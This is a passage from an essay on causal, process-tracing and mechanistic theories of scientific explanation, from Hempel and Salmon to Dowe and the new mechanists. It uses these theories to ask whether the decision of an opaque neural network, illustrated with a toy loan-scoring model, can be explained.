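# Causal and mechanistic accounts of scientific explanation, and whether they can explain machine decisions

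## Causal explanation, causal realism and trained models

Philosophers of science use "explanation" narrowly, to mean an answer to a question about why something happens. This excludes explaining what a word means or how to bake a pie, and it also excludes plain description, however accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, whose entry on a species may be entirely true and still explain nothing that a biologist wants to know about it. According to one family of views, a description must give causes to explain anything. Causal realism about explanation, a strong version of this view, holds that causal relations exist independently of what anyone thinks and that explanations succeed by reporting them.

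Philosophers developed the view with eclipses, tides and diseases in mind. People now also want explanations for the outputs of trained neural networks, such as a refused loan, a flagged X-ray or a paragraph of text. The engineers who run such a network can inspect every number inside it, yet they often cannot say why it produced a particular output. Whether a causal explanation is available depends a good deal on what a causal explanation has to contain, which philosophers were debating long before these systems existed.

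### Explanation as derivation from laws

The account that causal theorists were reacting against gave causes no special place. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining a fact means deducing it from laws of nature plus a statement of the particular circumstances. Their proposal goes by the name of the deductive-nomological model, or D-N model, after the Greek *nomos*, "law". The thing that needs explaining is the explanandum, the premises that explain it are the explanans, and Hempel laid the two out like an argument in a logic textbook:

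> C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (statements of particular facts)  
> L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)  
> Therefore E (the explanandum)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, a deductive-nomological explanation of E must derive E logically from true premises, including at least one law that the deduction needs.

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel applied the model to something the philosopher John Dewey noticed while washing dishes. Dewey took some glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, stopped, and then shrank back inside. The particular facts are that the glasses were hotter than the surrounding air, that they trapped cool air, and that a film of soapy water joined rim to plate. The laws are the gas laws and laws about heat exchange and the elasticity of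 soap film. Together, the facts and laws entail that the trapped air warms, expands and pushes the film outwards, then cools and lets it back. Someone who knew all this beforehand would have expected the bubbles, and for Hempel, this is what it means to understand why they appeared.

Hempel's account of explanation depends on the notion of a law, which he admitted he could not satisfactorily define. "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be true, but it doesn't explain why any member is bald, and it gives no reason to think that a man with hair would have gone bald if he had joined. By contrast, the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure supports a claim about what would have happened to an unheated cylinder of oxygen if it had been heated.

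In Hempel's account, causes explain only by way of laws. The claim that a dropped cigarette set fire to a haystack implies that under certain conditions, perhaps not fully known, a lit cigarette in hay always leads to a fire. He compared a causal claim with its laws left vague to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes more valuable as the location is narrowed down. He also allowed explanations without causes. The law t = 2π√(l/g), where t is a pendulum's period, l its length and g the acceleration of free fall, lets one deduce that a pendulum 100 centimetres long takes about two seconds for a full swing. Hempel counted this deduction as an explanation, even though he thought nobody would say that the length caused the period, since the pendulum has both at the same moment.

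### The flagpole, the barometer and the pills

From about 1958, critics produced arguments that met all of Hempel's conditions but plainly explained nothing. *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of the philosopher Wesley Salmon's history of the debate, collects the ones that became standard.

The flagpole example comes from Sylvain Bromberger. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow on level ground from the pole's height, the sun's elevation and the law that light travels in straight lines. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. One can use the same law to deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length just as validly, but hardly anyone thinks that the shadow explains why the pole is ten metres tall.

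The barometer example shows a different fault. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever the reading drops sharply. The law and the reading then entail that a storm will follow, so a sailor could predict it. Yet the reading does not explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. In the pills example, John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills all year and does not become pregnant. That result follows from true premises, including the exceptionless generalisation that no man who regularly takes the pills becomes pregnant, but the pills are not why he does not become pregnant.

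These deductions fail as explanations because one runs in the wrong direction, one links two effects of a shared cause, and one cites an irrelevant factor. The cases became so influential because a single requirement, that explaining an event means citing its causes, would rule out all three. The shadow does not cause the pole that casts it, the barometer does not cause the storm, and the pills do not cause Jones's failure to conceive.

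That is a good argument that a deduction from laws can fail to explain, but it does not show, as people sometimes assume, that only causes could supply what is missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher looked instead to a theory's power to unify many phenomena. One can also dispute individual cases, for instance by denying that the generalisation about men and pills is a law, though anyone who does so needs to give a reason.

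Hempel had already considered the problem of direction, using his pendulum example. The law also lets one deduce the length from the period, but people find that deduction much less explanatory. He thought the reason might be that a person can change the length at will and so control the period, whereas the reverse seems impossible. He rejected this reason because one can also change the period at will, by changing the length. His reply is less convincing than it looks. Moving the pendulum to the Moon, where gravity is weaker, changes the period but not the length, so there is an asymmetry after all. Hempel also objected that he could not see what precise sense to give to the idea of one thing's "bringing about" another, and this objection has held up better. A causal theorist who leaves the idea unexplained has only replaced one undefined word, "law", with another.

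### What a causal realist claims

Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, made the positive case for causes using Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that knows every regularity in nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment. The demon can work out everything that has happened or will happen, but Salmon argued that its scientific knowledge might still be incomplete. Mariners before Newton could forecast the tides from the position and phase of the moon, yet they rightly thought that they did not understand the tides. On Salmon's view, the demon may lack knowledge of "the mechanisms of production and propagation of structure in the world".

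Causal realism holds that there are facts about what causes what, and that they would be the same whatever anyone believed. The causal account of explanation holds that to explain something is to report such facts. A philosopher can accept causal realism but deny that every explanation reports causes, perhaps because some explanations seem to be purely mathematical. A philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant can explain events by their causes while holding that causation is something the mind must contribute in order to have experience at all.

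The oldest opposition comes from David Hume. Watch one billiard ball strike another, and all that the senses deliver is one motion and then a second. After enough repetitions the mind passes from the first to an expectation of the second, and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains his argument, the idea that the second ball *must* move comes from this inner feeling of certainty, which people then project onto the balls. A follower of Hume therefore denies that any necessity in the world ties effects to causes. What there is, outside the mind, is the regular succession of one kind of event upon another. (Scholars still dispute whether Hume meant that there is nothing more, or only that nobody can know of it.)

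Whether a Humean must oppose causal realism depends on how demanding the realism is. Regular successions occur whether or not anyone thinks about them, so a Humean can accept a mild version that requires only mind-independence. Chakravartty (2005), in *Causal Realism*, sets a stricter test, on which causation must also involve some form of necessity. Chakravartty argues that regularities may be enough for prediction but do not explain why there are such regularities. A Humean will answer that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that a necessity nobody could ever detect, as Chakravartty grants, is a poor place to stop. Even Salmon's theory fails the stricter test, since Chakravartty describes it as "disinterested in causal realism". The mild version is enough for questions about explanation, because they require only that there be a fact about what caused what, which an explanation can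 get right or wrong.

In that sense the view has had a varied following. Salmon gave it its best-known form in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* calls a milestone. He tied causation to physical processes, such as a ball in flight, and tried to stay within broadly Humean limits. Others rejected those limits. Nancy Cartwright, who doubts that even physics has exact laws, starts from what things are able to do. She and John Dupré wrote, in a passage quoted in *Causal mechanisms* (2008), that "things and events have causal capacities". Rom Harré and Roy Bhaskar likewise took the powers of things as basic and regularities as their consequence. Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, applies the idea to history in *Causal realism and historical explanation* (2012). To explain France's collapse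 in the war of 1870, Little would have historians study how the French railways behaved when the army suddenly had to mobilise. Such a study would imply nothing about Italian railways, which resembled the French ones in some ways and differed in others, and Little sees no hope of a general law of rail systems.

### Causal history and inner workings

Salmon distinguished two forms of causal explanation, etiological and constitutive. An etiological explanation describes the causal processes and interactions that led up to an event. A constitutive explanation describes the inner workings of the thing being explained.

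Salmon illustrates causal history with the American soldiers who watched the Smokey atomic test from close range in 1957. A report two decades later recorded eight cases of leukaemia among 2,235 of them. Explaining one man's illness means tracing the radiation from the nuclear reactions in the bomb, across the space between, and into the cells it damaged. This explanation works even though well under one per cent of the men developed leukaemia, so nobody could have expected it in any one of them. That is awkward for theories like Hempel's, which hold that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected.

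A constitutive explanation accounts for the behavior of a whole by what its parts are doing at the same time, rather than by earlier events. In the case of Dewey's glasses, an earlier event, the transfer from suds to plate, explains why the trapped air grew warm, but no earlier event explains why warm air pushes harder on a soap film. It does so because air consists of molecules, which move faster when the air is hotter and so strike the film harder and more often. Salmon thought that the gas law had little or no explanatory power until the molecular theory explained the law itself.

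### What a neural network is, and why people call it opaque

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. A lender's model might take in an applicant's income and debts, and an image classifier takes in the brightness of each pixel. A language model takes in text, which the software first cuts into short pieces and converts to numbers. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others alone. The result, called the neuron's activation for that input, feeds into the next layer.

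Suppose a toy network scores loan applications using income and debts, in tens of thousands of pounds, and an applicant has an income of 4 and debts of 3. Neuron A has weights of 1 and −1, so its total is 4 − 3 = 1 and its activation is 1. Neuron B has weights of −0.5 and 1, so its total is −2 + 3 = 1 and its activation is also 1. The output neuron multiplies A by 2 and B by −3 and adds 0.5, which gives a score of −0.5. The lender refuses anyone who scores below zero. If the debts fall to 2, A rises to 2, B falls to 0, the score becomes 4.5, and the lender approves the loan. In a network this small, it is easy to see that A measures how far income exceeds debts, that B activates when debts exceed half of income, and that B caused the refusal.

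In a real network, the weights are set by training rather than chosen by a person. They start at random values. The software runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error in the outputs, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights a little accordingly. After many repetitions, the outputs are good. A language model learns in this way to predict the next piece of text, and it outputs a probability for each possible continuation.

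Anyone who has a large language model's files can read all of its billions of weights and, with enough patience, could retrace every multiplication. The arithmetic is fully determined, except that many systems make a random draw at the end to pick among the likely continuations. People still call such a model opaque because they cannot follow how it reaches its outputs. Opacity in this sense differs from secrecy, which a court order could end. It arises partly because there are so many weights and partly because the weights have no labels. A and B had clear meanings because someone chose their weights for that purpose, whereas training adjusts weights only to reduce errors, and nothing in the procedure requires a neuron to stand for anything that has a name in English.

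Someone who holds a model's weights is in roughly the position of Laplace's demon and can predict every output. She can also write out a deduction much like Hempel's, with the weights and the input as the particular facts and the laws that govern the hardware as the laws. Her deduction follows the causal order of the calculation from input to output, which a deduction by Salmon's demon might not have done. Yet a refused applicant learns nothing he wanted to know from several billion multiplications, and she may not learn much either. Either this is a complete explanation that nobody can use, or explaining takes more than a complete list of causes. The choice between the two is connected to an older dispute over whether an explanation is a set of causes in the world or a representation that makes something understood.

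### Three questions about a machine decision

People who ask "Why did the machine decide that?" may want different things. An applicant the lender turned down is asking about a single event, why this input gave this output. The answer is a causal history, a fraction of a second long, from the input numbers through the layers to the score. In the toy network, debts of more than half of income switched on neuron B, which pulled the score below zero.

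An auditor who wants to know how the lender will treat next year's applicants asks instead how the model performs this kind of task. The answer describes the model's inner workings: the network compares income with debts and adds a penalty once debts pass half of income. This is a constitutive explanation, and it covers inputs that nobody has tried yet.

The developer may ask why training produced this model rather than another. The answer is again a history, this time of the model, and it includes the training examples, the measure of error and the random initial weights. For example, the lender's staff may have used to refuse people with heavy debts, and training may have treated the records of their decisions as the correct answers.

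People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Suppose the training records contain very few self-employed borrowers. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether being self-employed made any difference to a particular refusal. Or suppose someone reruns an application with lower debts and the loan is approved. She has learned that the debts mattered in this case, but she still has little idea how debts affect the model's decisions in general.

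A causal explanation of a decision does not show whether the decision was right. Hempel distinguished why-questions that seek an explanation from those that seek grounds for believing something. Salmon set aside requests for justification, such as a demand to know why one employee got a larger raise than another, to which the answer was that she had earned less than a male colleague in the same kind of job. The refused applicant may well want a justification most of all. A causal explanation could establish that his postcode drove the refusal, but whether a lender may refuse people because of their postcode is a question of law and fairness that a more detailed account of the calculation will not answer.

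## Salmon and Dowe on tracing causal processes

Salmon did not begin with causes. His first replacement for Hempel's model, which he published in 1971, dealt only in probabilities. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a population A if it changes the probability of B:

> P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

On this account, one explains why a member of the population has B by sorting the population by every factor that changes the probability of B and saying which group the member belongs to. The probability in that group need not be high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the model gives the right answer about the pills, because a man's probability of becoming pregnant is zero whether or not he takes them. A falling barometer reading does raise the probability of a storm, but among occasions when the air pressure has dropped, storms are equally common whatever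 the barometer shows. Salmon, using a phrase from his teacher Hans Reichenbach, said that the drop in pressure "screens off" the reading from the storm.

But probabilities alone don't determine what causes what. Suppose a falling barometer needle lowered the air pressure, and the low pressure then caused the storm. Pressure would still screen off the reading from the storm, and the probabilities could be the same as they are now. Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, gives a similar example, which he credits to Ellis Crasnow. A businesswoman usually takes the 8:00 bus and makes herself instant coffee at the office. On the occasional days when she takes the 7:00 bus, a colleague from another site comes to the office and there is fresh coffee. Statistically, the early bus looks like a common cause of the colleague's visit and the fresh coffee. But no causal process connects the bus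 to the coffee, and the real common cause is an appointment her secretary made by phone the day before.

### Processes, marks and interactions

By 1984 Salmon had decided that the missing element was a physical connection. His theory starts from processes, meaning anything that keeps a consistent character over time, such as a ball in flight, a pulse of light or a moving shadow. Some processes carry causal influence from place to place, while others only appear to.

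Salmon's favourite illustration was a spotlight that rotates in the middle of a round building. If a red filter is held in the beam, the light is red from there all the way to the wall. If the filter is held against the wall instead, the moving spot turns red as it crosses the filter but goes white again as soon as it has passed. Salmon counted the beam as a causal process because it transmits the mark, and the spot as a pseudo-process because it does not. Shadows are pseudo-processes for the same reason. Physicists need this distinction too. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, notes that on a distant enough wall the spot could move faster than light. This does not violate relativity, because nobody could use the spot to send a message from one part of the wall to another.

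"Transmits" sounds like the hidden power that Hume said nobody could observe. Salmon's answer drew on Bertrand Russell's treatment of Zeno's arrow, in which moving from A to B is just being at each point in between at the corresponding moment. Likewise, a process transmits a mark from A to B if the mark is present at every stage in between without anything renewing it. Salmon thought this was the connection Hume had looked for in vain, and that one could check for it with a filter.

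Causal processes carry influence, and a causal interaction occurs when two of them cross and change each other in ways that last after the crossing. For example, when two cars collide, both are left with dents. Two beams of light that cross disturb each other where they meet but then continue unchanged, so their crossing is not a causal interaction.

In a billiards example, a 170-gram cue ball rolls at two metres a second straight into a stationary eight ball of the same mass. Each ball is a causal process, because a scratch on it would stay there as it rolled. If the collision loses no energy, the cue ball stops and the eight ball moves off at two metres a second. The collision is a causal interaction, because neither change would have happened without it and both persist. To explain why the eight ball dropped into the corner pocket, one traces its path back to the collision, the cue ball's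 path back to the cue stick, and so on, as far back as one likes.

Salmon summed up his difference from Hempel by rewording Hempel's claim that an explanation shows *that* events fit into a "nomic nexus", a network of laws. In Salmon's version, an explanation shows *how* events fit into a "causal nexus", the network of processes and interactions.

This account has much in its favor. It rules out the barometer as a cause of the storm, because no process leads from the needle to the storm. It also handles cases that defeat a simple appeal to what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a baseball is on course to break a window when a stray bullet shatters the pane first. The window would have broken without the bullet, but only the bullet reached the glass. Scientists also look for causes by following marks, as when they use radioactive tracers. In *Mechanistic and Neo-mechanistic Accounts of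 Causation*, Campaner (2013) supports Salmon's account with an example from medicine, where nineteenth-century doctors identified a disease by the lasting signature its cause left in the tissue, such as the tubercle in tuberculosis.

### From marks to conserved quantities

Nancy Cartwright pointed out to Salmon a problem with defining causal processes by their ability to transmit marks. Someone might fit a red lens to the lamp a few nanoseconds before the spot reaches the filter on the wall. The spot then turns red at the filter and stays red without further intervention at the wall, so it appears to have transmitted the mark. To rule this out, Salmon had to add the requirement that the spot would have stayed white if nobody had marked it. His definition now contained a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise.

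Philip Kitcher found cases that Salmon's added counterfactual requirement did not exclude. In one, a vehicle on skis slides across an ice rink and casts a shadow. Someone throws an object that lands on the shadow's edge and slides along at the same speed. The shadow's outline changes then and stays changed, and it would not have changed otherwise, so the shadow is a causal process by Salmon's definition. Kitcher also argued that the account now relied entirely on counterfactuals. If what matters is whether the window would have broken without the ball, one could apparently drop the processes and keep the counterfactuals.

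The mark test also excluded some processes that should count as causal. A causal process was supposed to continue by itself, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, a sound wave needs a medium at every step and an electric current needs a field to drive it.

Salmon gave up the marks. In *Causality without Counterfactuals* (1994), Salmon adopted a version of a proposal by Phil Dowe (1992), whose idea was to ask what a process actually has rather than what it could carry. Physics recognises certain conserved quantities, among them energy, momentum and electric charge, whose total in an isolated system never changes. Call an object's path through space and time its world-line. Dowe's definitions then come to this:

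- A causal interaction is a crossing of world-lines at which objects exchange a conserved quantity.
- A causal process is the world-line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity.

A shadow has a shape and a speed but no energy, momentum or charge, so it is not a causal process under Dowe's definition. Salmon accepted Dowe's definition of interaction but tightened the definition of process, requiring the object to *transmit* a nonzero amount of a conserved quantity. An object transmits a quantity between A and B if it has a fixed amount of it at A, at B and everywhere in between, and takes part in no exchange of that quantity on the way. Salmon wanted to exclude the series of wall patches that a moving spotlight lights up one after another, which has energy at every stage only because the lamp keeps supplying it.

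The new theory can explain why a baseball breaks a window and an air molecule does not, even if both hit the glass at the same instant. A baseball at 30 metres a second carries about 4 kilogram-metres per second of momentum, while a nitrogen molecule at room temperature carries about 2 × 10⁻²³. Only the baseball has enough momentum to account for that of the flying glass, and Salmon could draw this distinction without asking what would have happened if the ball had missed.

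Hitchcock doubted that the conserved quantity account had eliminated counterfactuals. A quantity counts as conserved if it stays constant in an isolated system, and a system is isolated if nothing outside it interacts with it causally. The definition of causal interaction therefore seems circular. Perhaps the least troublesome solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to McDaniel, is to consider only one isolated system, the whole universe. This is a technical objection, and Hitchcock also raised a more damaging one.

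### The chalk on the cue ball

In an example of Hitchcock's, a pool player rubs blue chalk on her cue before her shot. Some of the chalk comes off on the cue ball, which rolls away with a blue spot, hits the eight ball and sinks it. The spot has nothing to do with the eight ball going in.

Salmon's 1984 theory does not let us conclude that the cue ball's momentum, rather than its chalk spot, explains where the eight ball ends up. The cue left the spot on the ball, which kept it while rolling, so the spot is a transmitted mark, as is the ball's momentum. Either is enough to make the rolling ball a causal process, and the theory does not distinguish between them beyond that. Appealing to conserved quantities excludes the chalk's colour but still includes irrelevant properties. The cue ball carries linear momentum, spin and electric charge, and in Hitchcock's example only the linear momentum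 affects where the eight ball ends up.

The features that make a process causal may not be the ones that matter to the outcome, as the birth control pills example again shows. When John Jones swallows a pill, it dissolves, enters his blood and undergoes chemical changes, all through causal processes. Tracing those processes doesn't reveal that they make no difference to whether he becomes pregnant, though they can prevent pregnancy in a woman. Salmon had used this example to show that Hempel's model admits irrelevant factors, but his own model admits them too.

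Dowe later tried to fix this problem within the theory by requiring a chain of exchanges to link the specific quantity involved in the cause to the specific quantity involved in the effect. Suppose a rolling steel ball picks up an electric charge on its way to hitting a second ball. No interaction links the ball's charge to its momentum, so the charging correctly counts as irrelevant to the collision. But the fix covers only conserved physical quantities. Applying it to Jones would require restating "did not become pregnant" in terms of energy, momentum and charge, and it is hard to imagine how that could be done.

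In 1997 Salmon conceded that Hitchcock's criticism was "sound". He compared his map of processes and interactions to a model of a telephone network that shows all the lines and connections but none of the messages. He therefore restored probabilities to his account, now holding that explanation requires both statistical relevance and connecting processes, and calling both "indispensable".

The combination handles the standard examples well. The early bus changes the probability of fresh coffee, but no causal process connects them. The pills involve a causal process, but they do not change a man's probability of pregnancy. Balls with blue spots presumably sink other balls no more often than clean balls with the same momentum.

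The difficulty lies in that last condition. Good players may chalk their cues more carefully, in which case blue-spotted balls do sink more shots and the spot passes both of Salmon's tests. Salmon would reply that we have to compare shots with the same momentum and direction, and among those the spot makes no difference. But we can't hold everything fixed. Among shots in which the eight ball leaves the collision at the same speed and angle, the cue ball's momentum makes no further difference either, yet it was still relevant. Choosing what to hold fixed takes causal knowledge. Salmon's processes supply some of it, since they show that the eight ball's motion comes after the collision. They are less help with two properties that travel together on one ball. If a player chalked her cue before every hard shot and never before a soft one, the same process would carry both properties, and her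 record would contain no hard shots without a spot to compare.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is similarly sceptical, because different causal claims can imply the same statistics and adding processes is not guaranteed to decide between them. The obvious test is to give the player a clean cue and ask her to hit hard. Salmon mentions controlled experiments as a way to test statistical relevance, and he came to treat "the window would not have broken without the ball" as a limiting case of such relevance. This brings back the counterfactuals he had worked to remove, though he could say that observed frequencies now support them. Woodward went much further in examining how interventions identify what matters.

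### Causes that are absences

If someone goes on holiday and their houseplant dies because nobody watered it, no energy or momentum passes to the plant from the watering that did not happen. The same can be true of double prevention, in which one event prevents something that would have prevented another. If a thief locks up the signalman who would have stopped a train, this helps to explain the crash, but the thief need not go near the train or pass anything on to it.

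Dowe denied that these are cases of causation and called them quasi-causation instead. On his definition, an omission quasi-causes an outcome if some real process caused the outcome and the omitted act would have prevented it by interacting with that process. Failing to water the plant meets this definition because the plant died of drying out, and water would have interfered with the drying. Dowe conceded that people say "cause" in such cases. He thought they do so because causation and quasi-causation play similar roles in explaining, inferring and deciding what to do.

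Dowe's treatment of omissions as quasi-causation is reasonable as an account of the physics of causation, but awkward for a theory of explanation. It defines quasi-causation by a counterfactual, and the conserved-quantity theory was meant to avoid counterfactuals. Jonathan Schaffer objected that if quasi-causation does everything in explanation that causation does, it has the better claim to be called causation. Even if Dowe keeps the name, the problem remains, because citing the missing water explains what happened to the plant without describing a process. The definition is also very broad. The neighbours and the postman did not water the plant either, and their omissions fit the definition as well as the owner's does. The theory again needs something more to determine which omissions matter.

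### A gas that expands

When a gas moves from one container into another twice as large at a steady temperature, its pressure falls by half. The gas law predicts this, but on Salmon's view the explanation has to come from the molecules, which are the causal processes here. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and in ordinary air each travels roughly a ten-millionth of a metre between collisions. On a literal reading of Salmon's definition, each of these short flights is a separate causal process, so each molecule goes through several billion causal processes a second.

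In *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* (1989), Woodward argued that Salmon must choose between an impossible explanation of a gas's pressure, which traces every molecular collision, and a trivial one, which says only that the gas consists of molecules that collide according to Newton's laws and somehow produce the pressure. Physicists instead make general assumptions about how the molecules' speeds vary and what forces act when they collide, then derive and solve an equation for how the whole collection behaves. No individual collision appears in the result. Woodward adds that physicists leave out causal detail partly because they want something general that they can solve, a reason that concerns what people can work with rather than the gas itself.

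Salmon said that how much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose. To explain how a bullet killed someone, for instance, one can ignore its tiny exchanges with the air. This is sensible, but it helps less with the gas, where the collisions can't be ignored because they are the whole mechanism.

Woodward also argues that even if someone traced every molecule, she would still miss something. The molecules could have started in an enormous number of other arrangements, and nearly all of them would have led to the same final pressure, so the result was not a fluke of one particular set of collisions. A record of what the molecules did cannot include this fact, because it concerns paths they did not take.

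### Railton's ideal text

Peter Railton's *Probability, explanation, and information* (1981) offers a way to answer the objection that causal explanation requires too much. Railton separates the explanations that people give from an ideal explanatory text, which would set out everything that an event was due to but which nobody has to write. A statement is explanatory if it gives some true information about what the text contains, and more explanatory the more it gives. "The baseball did it" gives one line of the text for the broken window. "The gas is a swarm of colliding molecules" gives a little of the text for the pressure, and the physicists' equation gives much more. Salmon's "complete causal structure" is a similar idea, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, it is a physical thing and Railton's is a text.

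I find no good reason to hold length against Salmon once this distinction is in place.

Railton, who thought laws basic to explanation, could include in his explanatory text the general facts that make most starting arrangements end the same way. Salmon's structure cannot include these facts because it contains only the processes and interactions that actually occur. Completeness also doesn't settle which facts are relevant. A full account of the pool shot that listed every property of the ball would include the chalk, unless whoever compiled it already knew to leave the chalk out.

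### What the view says of a computer

The conserved-quantity theory fits computers rather well. Electric currents were difficult cases for the mark test, but charge is a conserved quantity, and a chip works by moving it. In principle, an engineer could record every movement of charge between the arrival of a loan application and its refusal. By Salmon's and Dowe's definitions, that record would trace the causes of the refusal without gaps.

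Suppose, though, that the lender's toy network takes the applicant's reference number as a third input, and that both neurons give it a weight of zero. The chip still fetches the number, charges and discharges the wires that hold its digits, multiplies it by zero and adds the result to the total. These steps appear in the record alongside the handling of the debts and are just as causal, but the reference number, like the chalk on the cue ball, makes no difference to the outcome.

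In a network this small, anyone can see from the zero weight that the reference number does not affect the score. The zero shows that *no* reference number would have changed the score, which goes beyond what the charges did in this run. Training seldom leaves a weight at exactly zero, and a large network has billions of weights, so an engineer usually cannot tell by looking at them whether an input mattered. She has to know what the network would have done with a different input, and a recording of a single run does not include that.

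## The new mechanists on parts and organisation

Salmon distinguished causal histories from inner workings, but he wrote mostly about histories and took most of his examples from physics. From the early 1990s, a group of philosophers who studied biology and neuroscience took up inner workings, which he had left undeveloped. They called themselves the new mechanists to distinguish themselves from Descartes and other seventeenth-century thinkers who hoped to explain all change by bodies pushing against one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), nearly all of them came from history and philosophy of science programmes at Chicago and Pittsburgh, and they started from what biologists do. Biologists look for the mechanism of protein synthesis or muscle contraction, and when they find it, they think they have explained something. They seldom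 cite strict laws or add up momentum.

### What counts as a mechanism

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) was mainly about how scientists search for mechanisms. Stuart Glennan gave the first explicit definition of a mechanism in 1996. He defined the mechanism behind a behaviour as a complex system whose parts produce that behaviour by interacting according to "direct causal laws". In 2002 he replaced the laws with generalisations that still hold when someone changes the things they relate. This is a better fit for biology, which has few laws without exceptions.

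In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published the definition that drew most attention to the movement. They defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finish. The definition treats what the parts do as equal in importance to the parts themselves. A sodium ion is an entity and its diffusing is an activity, and a description of a mechanism must include both kinds of thing. The definition also brings in time, because a mechanism now has stages.

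Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The word "function" fits hearts and kidneys but excludes the erosion of a riverbank, which has a mechanism but serves no purpose. Requiring mechanisms to be "regular" causes a similar problem, since historians talk about the mechanism that led to the First World War, which operated only once. Glennan later proposed a minimal definition that drops both words. It requires only parts that act on one another in an arrangement that makes them "responsible for" what is being explained. Many new mechanists now accept this definition, partly because it is vague. "Responsible for" covers both a virus that causes a fever and a set of brain cells that underlies a capacity to remember.

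Under all these definitions, a mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when someone touches its head. There is a mechanism for backing away, but there is no such thing as the mechanism of the worm. Similarly, a car's brake pads are part of the mechanism that stops the car but not of the one that heats the cabin.

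The definitions also agree that a mechanism is organised, which distinguishes it from what the philosopher William Wimsatt called an aggregate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates his distinction with a sandpile and a mantel clock. The pile's mass is the sum of the masses of its grains, and swapping two grains changes nothing, whereas swapping two of the clock's wheels stops it. Most real systems fall between these extremes. Salmon's example of inner workings, a gas in a container, is close to the sandpile, because its molecules can change places without affecting the pressure.

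### A worked example: the action potential

Nerve cells, after which engineers named the neurons in artificial networks, signal with brief electrical spikes called action potentials. New mechanists use this example more than any other. During a spike, at any point along a nerve fibre, the voltage inside the membrane relative to the outside rises from about −65 millivolts to about +35 and falls back within a few milliseconds.

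The mechanism's parts are the cell membrane, charged atoms called ions, and proteins called channels. The membrane is a fatty film that ions cannot cross unaided. Sodium ions are about ten times as concentrated outside the cell as inside, and potassium ions are about thirty times as concentrated inside as outside. Channels span the membrane, and each forms a pore that admits mainly one kind of ion. Some potassium channels stay open when the cell is at rest. Other channels, some for sodium and some for potassium, have gates that respond to voltage.

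Each kind of ion tends to spread to where it is scarcer, until the voltage pulls it back just as hard. For potassium that balance comes at about −90 millivolts, and for sodium at about +60. Let g stand for how easily each ion can cross, its conductance. If one ignores other ions, then whenever the voltage V is momentarily steady it is an average of the two balance points, weighted by conductance:

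> V = (g_K × (−90) + g_Na × 60) / (g_K + g_Na)

Suppose that at rest potassium crosses five times as easily as sodium. Then V = (−450 + 60)/6 = −65. If at the top of the spike sodium crosses five times as easily as potassium, V = (−90 + 300)/6 = +35. So to explain the spike, one has to explain how the conductances swap places and swap back. The steps are these:

1. A signal from another cell or a sense organ raises the voltage at one patch of membrane to about −50.
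2. The gates of the sodium channels open within a fraction of a millisecond. Sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels.
3. As the voltage nears its peak, another part of each sodium channel swings into place and plugs the pore.
4. The gated potassium channels respond to the same rise in voltage, but more slowly, and by now many of them are open. Potassium flows out and the voltage falls, usually to a little below its resting level.
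5. The potassium gates close and the sodium channels unplug. Until they do, the patch cannot easily fire again.

Some of the sodium that enters also raises the voltage at the next patch, which then goes through the same steps. The patch behind has just fired and its sodium channels are still plugged, so the spike travels one way.

The parts would not produce the spike without the right arrangement and timing. If the potassium gates were as quick as the sodium gates, the outward current would cancel much of the inward one, and the spike would be small or absent. If the ions were evenly mixed, opening the channels would do almost nothing. Doubling the number of sodium channels would not double the height of the spike, because the voltage cannot pass +60 mV with any number of channels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out that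 an account like this gives more than a diagram of which variables affect which, because it includes where the parts are and when they act.

### How scientists find mechanisms

Bechtel and Richardson described the search for mechanisms as a kind of reverse engineering. Scientists identify what the system does, break that behaviour into simpler operations (decomposition), look for the parts that carry out those operations (localisation), and check whether the parts, put back together, would produce the behaviour. Research on the action potential followed this order fairly closely.

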